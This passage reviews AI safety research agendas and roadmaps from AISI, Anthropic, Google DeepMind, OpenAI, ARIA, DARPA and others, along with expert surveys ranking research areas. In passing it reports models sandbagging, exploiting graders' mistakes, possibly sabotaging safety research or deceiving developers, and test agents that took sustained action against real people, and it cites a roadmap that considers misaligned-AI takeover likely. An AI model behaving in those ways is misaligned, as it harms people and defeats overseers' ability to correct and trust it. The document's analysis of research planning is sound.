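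AISI had published no newer research agenda by late October 2026, nearly 18 months after the first. Its director's December 2025 review, *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), lists ten achievements, including tests of more than 30 advanced models to date and a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants. Several of these match items in the agenda, but Beaumont doesn't compare the two lists or mention any late or abandoned work, so funders can't tell from the review how the rest of the agenda is going.

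The summaries of later posts on AISI's blog allow a rough check of some items:

| Plan in May 2025 | What AISI published afterwards |
|---|---|
| Statistical tools for tests with little data | HiBayES, a statistical framework, later the same month |
| Realistic cyber ranges | Results for seven models on two ranges, by March 2026 |
| Ways to detect "sandbagging", when a model underperforms on purpose | A comparison of ten methods, December 2025 |
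| Tests of whether models would sabotage safety research | An update on testing recent models, April 2026 |
| Crime tests that include sound, images and video | A framework for fraud and cybercrime, early 2026, covering text-based models |
| Safeguards for open-weight models, such as filtering their training data | A test on biological models, October 2026: filtering works but may not survive further training |

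AISI evidently did much of what it had planned, but readers can't calculate a success rate from the table because it includes only items with a related post. HiBayES came out so soon after the agenda that it was probably almost finished when AISI listed the topic. The row on crime tests is the most useful for a reviewer, because the agenda had listed being limited to text as a weakness of the existing tests, and the new framework was still limited to text.

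In 2026 AISI showed that it can report on its own promises item by item. During a test of cyber skills, AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people. AISI disclosed this in August, paused its riskiest cyber tests, and committed to tighten limits on internet access, monitor tests while they run, and review how it designs them before resuming. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, AISI reported on each of the three changes, said that staff had made them, and described what remained to be done. The target was tied to an event, had an owner, and was reviewed publicly. It concerned AISI's own security, which is easier to plan than research, but an annual report on the agenda could use the same format.

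### Money without legal powers

AISI employs more than 100 technical staff. The British government planned an additional £120 million for it in the October 2026 budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

But AISI cannot compel companies to give it access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider AISI highly effective but point out that it depends on the companies' goodwill. A parliamentary report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of legal powers over model access among the gaps it identifies. One agenda item affected is the crime team's plan to analyse how people use chatbots for crime, in partnership with AI developers and the police. The team remains responsible for this work but can't complete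 it if the developers refuse to take part.

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by AISI on 12 October 2026, sets out the safety practices that AISI considers most urgent for AI developers. AISI added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements", so the document recommends these practices without committing any developer to follow them.

### What the Alignment Project pays for

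AISI also leads the Alignment Project, a fund that pays outside researchers. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, had given to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. By February 2026 the total was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR made a smaller contribution, committing $1 million to four projects in Canada (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

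AISI's *Our priority research areas* is the fund's list of topics for grant applicants. It starts from two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. AISI divides these into narrower questions for each academic discipline, so that an economist or a mathematician can go straight to the relevant part. Some parts are much more detailed than others, but AISI warns that this "should not be read as a signal" of importance. It also welcomes projects on questions not on the list. The list therefore fails the order test by design, and which research gets done depends largely on who applies.

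AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was about £450,000. AISI can also provide computing power and an expert to discuss the work with.

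A grant turns a broad question into a specific project that someone is responsible for. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will end up with. The Stanford project uses one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The researchers will test it at a meaningful scale and examine whether the added predictability helps them steer training towards safer solutions. They could find that it doesn't, which makes this a better target than most items in the priority documents, even though the announcement gives no date.

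Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Its developers train the checking part to act as little as possible on its own initiative. This is close to the goal-free overseer in the first Singapore Consensus, so an organization now has funding to develop one of that document's ideas.

Funders can also require dates and reports as a condition of funding. AISI's Challenge Fund, a separate programme with grants of up to £200,000, ties payments to milestone reports. Each project therefore has a small roadmap, but sixty such projects do not form a plan for the field unless someone has chosen them to fit together.

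In February 2026 AISI announced that applications for the next round of the Alignment Project would open "this summer". A later notice says that AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason. A researcher who had prepared a proposal for the summer was left with an agenda that still listed the work as a priority but no longer came with an offer to fund it.

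### What Anthropic asks other people to do

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) suggests work that outside researchers could do now and that AI developers would find useful later. Members of the company's Alignment Science team each described problems they thought important, and the result is "a tasting menu". The list does not commit Anthropic to working on any of them. The team says these are not necessarily subjects it is "actively working on, coordinating work in, or providing research support for", and in many cases it lacks the capacity to pursue them.

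The item on "activation monitoring" illustrates the level of detail. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it works. Researchers can train a simple detector to read them and judge, for instance, whether the model is writing insecure code. A model may be able to disguise its code from a weaker model that checks it, but it probably has less control over its own activations. However, researchers often train the detector on artificial examples of bad behaviour, so it may not recognise real ones. Anthropic sees "signs of life" but wants more research to make the method "reliable enough for deployment in production AI systems".

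A reader learns why the method might work, where it stands and what could go wrong. But there is no clear target, because "reliable enough" could mean catching half of the insecure code or nearly all of it. The list is also unranked. Still, its judgements of status are often good. For example, making a model forget dangerous knowledge "remains largely unsolved", and as far as the team knows, nobody has yet tried to detect automatically when a strong model understands something that a weaker one doesn't.

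One research topic could provide a metric for setting targets. Developers train a model with a reward signal, *R*, which might reflect whether human graders think an answer is correct. They want *R\**, which reflects whether the answer is actually correct. A clever model can learn to predict the difference, *R* − *R\**, and exploit the graders' mistakes. Anthropic suggests building test cases in which researchers know *R\** but train the model without it.

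In a related experiment, Burns and colleagues trained the strong model GPT-4 on answers from the much weaker GPT-2, and used the correct answers only to measure the result. Suppose the weak model scores 60% on a task and the strong one would score 90% if trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 75% after training on the weak model's answers, it has closed half the gap. A planner could aim to close 90% of the gap by a certain date, or before models exceed human experts at the task. Anthropic doesn't propose a figure.

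In *Core views on AI safety*, an older statement, Anthropic writes that it is "pursuing a variety of research directions", which at least commits its own staff. In September 2024 Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group there, published a list of goals that Anthropic or a similar developer would "need to accomplish" for the development of superhuman AI to go well. This list is closer to what a roadmap has to provide, but Bowman presented it as a personal best guess, so it does not bind the company.

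Outsiders have used the companies' publications to find out what they actually work on. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviews research published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Papers show which projects produced something publishable, but they show little about what a company plans to do next.

### Google DeepMind's readiness at any time

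Google DeepMind described its plans in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper concentrates on misuse and on misalignment, where a model pursues something its developers did not intend. It proposes two lines of defence against misalignment: training the model to behave well, and using monitoring and restricted access to limit the damage if it doesn't.

The paper describes it as plausible that very powerful systems will exist by 2030, but treats the timing as too uncertain to plan around a date. It therefore proposes an unusual "anytime" approach, with safeguards that the company could quickly add to its existing training methods. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, and it gives researchers a reason to prefer simple methods to elaborate ones. However, it is difficult to check as a target, because an outsider cannot tell whether the company would be ready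 if it had to act next month.

A partnership with AISI, extended in late 2025, covers some narrower topics. The two organisations agreed to share data and publish together on subjects including AI's effects on the economy and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning.

### The American center and the international network

The US government's counterpart to AISI was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, probably because of an instruction reported at the end of September in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Morales, 2026). The center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose web page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised 30 September 2026) summarizes the agency's focus for the general public. That focus includes "testing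 and evaluation" and "development of guidelines and standards". These activities have no end point, so the summary contains no target. It also gives no status or order.

Responsibility for the center's work is also less clear than in Britain. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a news report that three senior officials would move to the White House and work under two presidential advisers, whom the commerce secretary had invited to help manage the center. The center does produce results, such as a July 2026 joint assessment with AISI, which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had weaker cyber skills than the leading closed American models.

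Both bodies belong to an international network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, founded in 2024. The members have since dropped "safety" from its name and now call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their joint work is mostly on how to test models. In an exercise published in July 2025, they tested whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or pose cybersecurity threats. Singapore's institute led the work on leaks and fraud, and AISI led the work on cybersecurity. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a year later the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice.

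## What became of safety plans that set dates, owners or triggers

AISI and Anthropic published research agendas without deadlines, but a few other plans set dates, owners or triggers. OpenAI set a date for solving a central problem of AI safety, and a British funding agency scheduled a research programme in stages. The US government named the agencies responsible for three research subjects. Two researchers tied their plan to levels of AI capability instead of dates. OpenAI has also set dated goals for automating its own research, which are a useful comparison because they concern what AI can do rather than how safe it is.

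### Superalignment's four years

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how to make AI systems that are much smarter than people follow human intentions. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving "the core technical challenges" in four years, or by July 2027. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI also promised to devote to this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by the date of the announcement.

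The team planned to first build an AI system that was about as good at alignment research as a person, and then use vast amounts of computing power to let it work on the rest of the problem. To trust that first system, the researchers needed a training method, ways to check the resulting model, and a final test in which they would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their checks detected them.

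In a footnote, OpenAI said that to count as a success, the team's solution had to include evidence and arguments that convince "the machine learning and safety community". This standard is demanding because OpenAI could not declare success on its own. It is also hard to apply, since nobody speaks for that community and OpenAI didn't say how many of its members had to be convinced.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other work. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said it had never received anything close to 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and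 had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran the company, thanked him and described a different approach to safety, with more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was then developing.

OpenAI's promise of 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 was too vague to enforce. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team. The company had also promised the computing power to "the problem" of superintelligence alignment, with the new team as its main bet, so it could have counted computing power that other teams used.

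Superalignment had named owners, but they didn't control the chips the team needed. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win an argument about chips. In November 2023 he voted to remove Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Most of the sources said the team's chip shortage got worse after this, though one insisted it had existed from the start.

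The team published some research, including an experiment in which GPT-4 learned from the answers of the much weaker GPT-2. The team's deadline has not passed, but there is little sign that anyone will meet it. In September 2026 Sutskever's successor, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

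### The deadline OpenAI met

In October 2025 Altman announced two new goals: an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (both quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). OpenAI met the first goal on time. Its *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

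OpenAI backs this up with figures on how its researchers work. Until June 2026, AI agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on them. The agents also succeeded more often than in January. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half still required someone to step in at least once.

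That is compatible with the goal, because an intern works under direction. But OpenAI does not say how often the system had to succeed at tasks lasting several days, which are the hardest part of the definition. The company set the standard and decided that it had met it, which is normal for an internal goal. A government that wanted to tie a safety rule to the arrival of an automated researcher would need a stricter definition.

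The two cases are consistent with OpenAI taking deadlines for capabilities more seriously than deadlines for safety, but they also differ in other ways. The intern was due in 11 months and the alignment solution in four years. Researchers across the company had a reason to use better agents, whereas the Superalignment team had to compete with those researchers for chips. Altman may also have picked a date by which he expected the technology to arrive anyway. In that case, the goal was closer to a forecast and may not have sped anything up.

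Part of the 2023 plan has survived. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment, which is how the Superalignment team hoped to solve the problem. But the company now has a date for the researcher, and its announcement gives none for solving alignment. OpenAI admits that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI that improves itself and remains aligned.

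### A British programme overtaken by AI progress

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds ambitious research. It put £59 million into a programme whose first director, David Dalrymple, wanted mathematical guarantees that an AI system is safe. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, starts from a weakness of ordinary tests. Testers put a limited set of questions to a model and release it if few of the answers are unsafe, but this tells them little about the questions they didn't ask. He wanted a guarantee for every plausible situation. If *I* is the set of all starting conditions that the system might meet, the requirement is:

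P(unsafe outcome | *C*) ≤ *p*, for every *C* in *I*

In one example, Dalrymple set a limit of one in 10,000 on the probability that an AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. For an AI that balances an electricity grid, engineers would need a mathematical model of the grid and a precise definition of harm. Advanced AI would then search for a proof that the controller stays within the limit, and a much simpler program, which people can trust, would check the proof. He called this kind of safeguard a "gatekeeper".

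He divided the work into three areas, each meant to refute an objection:

- *Scaffolding*, the language and software for writing such models and checking proofs, would answer people who think nobody can define safety in the real world so precisely.
- *Machine learning* would show that an AI system with a guarantee can perform better than one without.
- *Applications* would show that organisations are willing to use such systems.

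ARIA wanted a demonstration by the end that AI could do better than existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field, such as electricity grids or clinical trials. Full use of the technology in that field had to be worth billions of pounds. This is a much better target than convincing a research community, because engineers can compare the new system with the old one.

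ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals issued in June 2025, set the most detailed schedule and came closer to a roadmap than most documents on AI safety research. It offered £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for all of the machine learning. Applicants had to propose a measure of progress for each objective, find out how well off-the-shelf tools already did on it, and predict how the measure would change over two years, taking into account that AI was improving anyway.

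Applications closed on 1 October 2025, and eight weeks later ARIA announced that it had cancelled the award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected, and that many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop would probably arrive without it. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants. When the agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, Dalrymple agreed to stop, and the chief executive approved the decision in a call.

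ARIA then dropped its planned second round of applications in physical systems such as power grids, and turned to cybersecurity. The original plan had assumed that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that progress had proved this assumption false. It is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to see whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

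The table compares the schedule of June 2025 with what followed.

| Due | Milestone | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The machine learning organisation approves the requirements for the software | ARIA never created the organisation |
| July 2026 | ARIA narrows the applications to two to four areas | It replaced the planned round with cybersecurity projects |
| September 2026 | The theory teams hand over a full specification of the new language | The programme page doesn't mention the result |
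| August–September 2027 | Developers finish the software and pass it to the machine learning organisation | Still to come, but someone else will have to maintain it |
| End of 2027 | Teams deliver products or real pilot projects | Still to come, with a different set of projects |

ARIA explained these changes unusually well. Nora Ammann took over as director and published a new plan in May 2026. She reports in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million went to the software tools, and that an international agreement to use AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely. An appendix matches the old names of the technical areas to the new ones. The second Singapore Consensus has nothing comparable for the items it dropped.

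But the new plan is harder to fail. Success in the narrow sense now means "credible proof points" (applications that demonstrate the method on important systems) and a toolkit that makes them possible. Ammann mentions comparisons with existing products, but no longer makes beating them the test for the whole programme. ARIA also now plans over shorter periods. Under its current *Safeguarded AI* call, new teams are to work in eight-week cycles, after which a separate team of attackers tests what they have built.

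Cancelling the award was probably sensible. Garcia and Bray expected planners to drop technologies that no longer looked worthwhile, and spending £18 million on abilities that AI companies would soon provide would have been worse. But they also expected planners to set the decision points in advance. Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the selection so late, and by then the agency had already paid several teams to spend three and a half months on their proposals. A rule such as "cancel if ordinary models reach this score by September" would have let the applicants see the risk. ARIA had asked them for the measures and baselines needed to write such a rule.

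### Owners without dates in the American plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned research on interpretability, control, and robustness against deliberate attacks to three named agencies, but the sentence assigning the work gave no date. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, was to lead a programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the standards body was then called.

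The administration also wanted the subjects to appear in a new national strategy for AI research. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, a think tank, welcomed both steps but hoped the agencies would add topics that companies neglect, such as how several AI systems interact. According to Breaking Defense, the Defense Department was also assigned to work with other departments to arrange AI "hackathons," where outsiders look for faults in a system.

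The agencies did start the research programme. In January 2026 they met eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies to agree on the most important problems. In June, 11 months after the Action Plan, they published the result as DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), which contains 15 challenges, five for each subject. One challenge concerns groups of AI agents in which an attacker has taken over some of them, which covers at least part of what O'Brien asked for.

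NSF said the document "will serve as a roadmap", and DARPA uses the same word, but the text is closer to a survey of open problems. One challenge is to design secure "sandboxes", closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do, which guarantee containment "without degrading mission effectiveness". DARPA doesn't say how much a sandbox may slow an agent, which attacks it must withstand, or when it must be ready. The challenges on each subject are in a rough order, from basic methods to more complicated uses and evaluation. As in most priority documents, judgements about where each problem stands are scattered through the text. For example, DARPA thinks nobody will be able to guarantee clean training data for models that learn from the whole internet, so it asks researchers to look for ways to cope with data that isn't clean.

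The programme does better on review and funding. DARPA promises to update the challenges every six months, so the first update is due around December 2026. A non-profit runs a forum through which universities can apply for funding. Each winning team gets 12 months and has to demonstrate its results to the council that selected it. First-round projects could each have a budget of up to $1.5 million. Like the grants from AISI's Alignment Project, these awards can turn a broad question into a project with an owner, and they also set an end date.

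It is too early to say what the research will achieve. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the forum's website, gives an undated count of 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The three federal agencies have at least started a programme, as the administration told them to. They took eleven months, which may be quick or slow for such agencies but can't be called late.

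### Triggers in place of dates

The fourth plan, "AI 2040", has no schedule. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published the essay in July 2026. It calls for the United States and China to agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and to delay superintelligence until about 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by one of the contributors, stresses that the essay is a recommendation, not a forecast.

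One of its supplements is an alignment roadmap by the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen. They call it "a very rough draft". It deals with a less fortunate world than the essay does. There is no agreement between the great powers, and a responsible company is between one and 12 months ahead of its nearest competitor. Greenblatt and Larsen recommend four phases:

1. *Preparation* has already begun. It lasts until AI makes the labour of AI researchers about three times as productive.
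2. *Mitigation* starts at that point. AI systems may now be able to deceive their developers in dangerous ways, but they can also do a lot of useful safety research. The company has to limit the danger while getting as much of this work out of them as it can.
3. *The pause* begins when AI systems have enough general ability to take over both AI development and the continuing work on safety. The company stops making them more capable and uses most of its lead over competitors to make them trustworthy.
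4. *After the handoff*, AI systems manage further development themselves, including the strategic decisions.

The company can pause before the trigger if its lead is large enough. It might also pause early if it doubts that it can control systems of that ability, but Greenblatt and Larsen think it is probably safer overall to accept some of that risk and save the time for preparing the handoff. The company may continue past the trigger if more capable systems would help with the safety research and it can still control them reliably.

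Capability determines when the pause begins, but not how long it lasts. A company six months ahead can pause for somewhat less than six months before a less careful competitor overtakes it. The third phase therefore has a time limit, which depends on how quickly the company's rivals catch up.

The triggers are also hard to measure. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday doesn't establish that the first phase has ended. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent may spend eight hours on an experiment that an experienced person would have rejected in ten minutes.

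Even very good agents may not triple a researcher's output. If they could do 60% of her work instantly, she would still need 40% of her old hours for the rest, so she would be 2.5 times as fast. To make her three times as fast, they would have to do two-thirds of the work instantly. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and hold back progress.

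The trigger for the pause is even vaguer, because Greenblatt and Larsen define it by its purpose, as the point at which AI systems would be capable enough for a handoff. A company can apply this definition only if it knows which abilities safety research requires, and no single score would show when AI systems have reached that point. AI systems could speed up other AI research enormously before they reach the trigger if safety research depends on a kind of conceptual thinking they are bad at.

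The roadmap also has no owner. It is advice to a company that may not exist, and Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to behave much less reasonably. They think developers will probably pass the important thresholds without a deliberate decision, as people become too slow to follow what the AI systems are doing. Even for a company that follows the plan, they consider a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome, because the plan leaves so little time for safety work.

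A capability trigger can work when a company has adopted it and knows what to do when a model reaches it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger precautions once a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its new model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. It restricted work on Astra to more secure computer systems without waiting for final proof. In the following week, the computing power it used for certain kinds of training and experiments on models of this class fell by 59%.

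Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The trigger therefore changed which models OpenAI worked on much more than how much training it did. It also didn't keep Astra off the market for long. Kahn reports that OpenAI began to release Astra at the start of September, as the first model it had ever rated critical. The policy required better security, and OpenAI provided it. A company would give up far more by obeying a trigger for a pause like the one Greenblatt and Larsen describe, so this case is weak evidence that any company would do so.

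### Why the cases say little about the effect of dates

None of these plans had passed a final deadline by December 2026, and the alignment roadmap was less than six months old. Superalignment lost its team after ten months, and Safeguarded AI lost its machine learning award before the main work on it had begun, so running out of time does not explain either loss. At OpenAI, the people who made the promise kept control of the resources it depended on. ARIA's plan depended on an assumption about the speed of AI progress that turned out to be wrong. Planners can guard against both problems, for example by stating how much computing power a team will get each quarter and deciding in advance which test results would end a project.

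These four cases can't show whether dates help. That would require comparing similar safety projects with and without deadlines, and these four differ in almost everything else, from their budgets to the kind of organisation behind them. The research intern arrived on schedule, but it might have arrived in the same month without a schedule. Failures are also easier to find among plans that set dates. Superalignment's team clearly didn't last four years, but if nobody made progress on an item in a list such as the Singapore Consensus, no deadline would be missed.

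## What surveys of experts and outside reviews add

Outsiders can supply some of what priority documents lack. They can ask experts which research matters most, which would help rank the items on a list, and they can track what researchers produce, which would help with a review.

### A ranking of research areas

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is the most direct attempt to rank research directions. It notes that none of the existing overviews, such as the Singapore Consensus and the Anwar survey, does this. The team divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them, mainly people who had written important papers in those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 answered, a response rate of 10.3% (the paper gives 10.6%). Roughly half of those who described their jobs were academics.

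For each area, respondents marked their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

- *Importance:* solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- *Tractability:* another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages, so the highest possible score was 25. They asked people to rate only areas they knew and received 546 assessments, about ten per person and five per area. They left out 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76. The table shows the top six and three lower-ranked areas, with the number of raters in brackets.

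| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
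| 5 | Tests for cyberattack skills | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding abilities that a model hides or nobody has measured | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 44 | Controlling who can get access to a model | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 45 | AI designs that allow proofs of safety | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| 76 | Mathematical analysis of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

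Practical work on testing and monitoring scored highest, and the theory of machine learning scored lowest. Access control and provably safe designs, in 44th and 45th place, have the same score for different reasons. The raters thought access control was very important but that $10 million would achieve little there, while they gave provably safe designs middling marks on both questions. A government with $100 million to spend might reasonably put access control near the top of its list.

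O'Brien and colleagues allow for this in their advice to funders. They recommend spending up to $10 million in the first two years on dangerous-capability tests, oversight tools and test environments for groups of agents. Larger programmes in computer security would follow over two to five years. This is a rough timetable for spending and doesn't specify what results are due by the end, but the Singapore Consensus has no equivalent.

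### How firm the ranking is

The top of the table depends on very few raters. Only three people rated the tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. That area would have ranked first if one of them had scored its tractability a point higher, and fifth if one had scored it a point lower. The sixth-ranked area's position is much more stable because 16 people rated it, so a one-point change by any of them would have moved it by one place at most.

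The survey also compares marks from different people. Raters marked the fields they work in, such as cyber tests or learning theory, so a generous group could push its own field up the list. This probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the few people who rated learning theory had chosen it as a subject they knew and still gave it low marks.

The surveyed experts may have been too pessimistic. The study of why training procedures favour some solutions over others ranked 75th, based on three ratings, but the Alignment Project funds closely related work in the Stanford project on optimisers.

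Respondents disagreed most about AI designs that allow proofs of safety. O'Brien and colleagues cite as one example a paper by Dalrymple and others that sets out the approach behind ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. The variance of the tractability marks was 2.97, so a typical mark was about 1.7 points from the average on a scale that spans only four points. Some experts were evidently enthusiastic and others thought the work would make no progress, but a funder who saw only the average of 3.33 might conclude that experts were lukewarm.

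They were also divided on limiting what a model can learn about harmful tasks during its original training. Five people rated its tractability, with a mean of 2.8 and a variance of 2.70, so their ratings must have been either 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1 or 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1. The area ranked 62nd. Later success in filtering biological hazards out of training data suggests that the higher ratings were at least partly justified.

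Respondents agreed much more about the areas rated near the top, partly because of the scale. If the average rating is 4.67 out of 5, no rating can be far above it and few can be far below. This limits the variance to about 1.2 in a large group, compared with 3.9 for an average of 3.33. But the 16 people who rated hidden abilities agreed far more closely than the scale required, with variances of 0.38 and 0.20.

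O'Brien and colleagues say that their 15 "most promising" areas all averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two averaged only 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability. The 29 unranked areas include everything under privacy, fairness, ethics and accountability. Auditing is one of these 29, so its absence from the ranking isn't evidence of how important it is.

### Rankings from 2026

An area can be important and tractable and still be a poor use of extra money because other people are already funding it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) took this into account when ranking projects for protecting AI systems and coping with AI-assisted attacks. Fourteen experts discussed and scored the projects at a workshop, seven others judged how difficult each would be, and the researchers checked how much work was already under way.

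The result was two lists of ten projects, one for importance and one for cost-effectiveness, and only two projects appeared on both. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first for importance, and a public collection of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Funders who agree with every score could therefore choose mostly different projects, depending on which list they use.

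The two surveys had similar results on at least one subject, "confidential computing", the use of special hardware to protect a model's parameters and data while the model is running. It ranked fourth for importance at the workshop but did not make the cost-effectiveness list. The IAPS respondents gave it 4.57 for importance and only 3.43 for tractability.

Many of the items Gekker and colleagues rank are policies rather than research. Three members of the team also have a commercial interest in the results, because they work for Irregular, which sells attack tests of AI systems, and standards for such tests ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The team discloses this interest, and the research organisation RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs of bias. Readers may still want to give that ranking somewhat less weight.

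*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a much larger group about the dangers themselves. In a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years. The experts thought dangerous capabilities and competition between developers would cause the most severe harm. They put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second, but the margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain. The study uses "catastrophe" broadly, to include a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths.

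This ranking can't simply be turned into a ranking of research, because competition between developers is near the top and it is hard to see what a laboratory could invent to stop it. The study is more useful as evidence of what modest precautions might achieve. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations carried on as usual, but only five if they adopted "pragmatic mitigations".

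The study also shows that a Delphi process with hundreds of people is feasible. This weakens one possible excuse for the second Singapore Consensus, in which Casper and Mindermann admit that contributors disagreed about how to prioritise. The study's many co-authors include Casper and Brian Tse, a member of the Consensus's steering committee.

Some people in the field doubt that technical research should come first. In February 2026, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked attendees of a small conference on existential risk which of 14 fields most needed significantly more resources, and let them choose up to three. Only 15% of the 58 who answered chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. Respondents most often chose advocacy, policy, pressure on companies, and relations between China and the United States.

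The question was about additional resources, so a respondent could believe technical research was vital but already had enough money. The sample is also narrow. One reader said the invitees represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject. The reader added that the organisers had given them essays promoting some of the views they later expressed. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays.

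### Who keeps track of the research

Arb Research's annual catalogue of technical AI safety work is the closest thing to a regular record of progress. The third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, contains around 800 links. The compilers went through every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv, all posts on a specialist forum and a year of Twitter, and sorted what they found into research programmes. A typical entry explains the idea, how it might reduce risk and some of the people involved. Many also list funders and critics.

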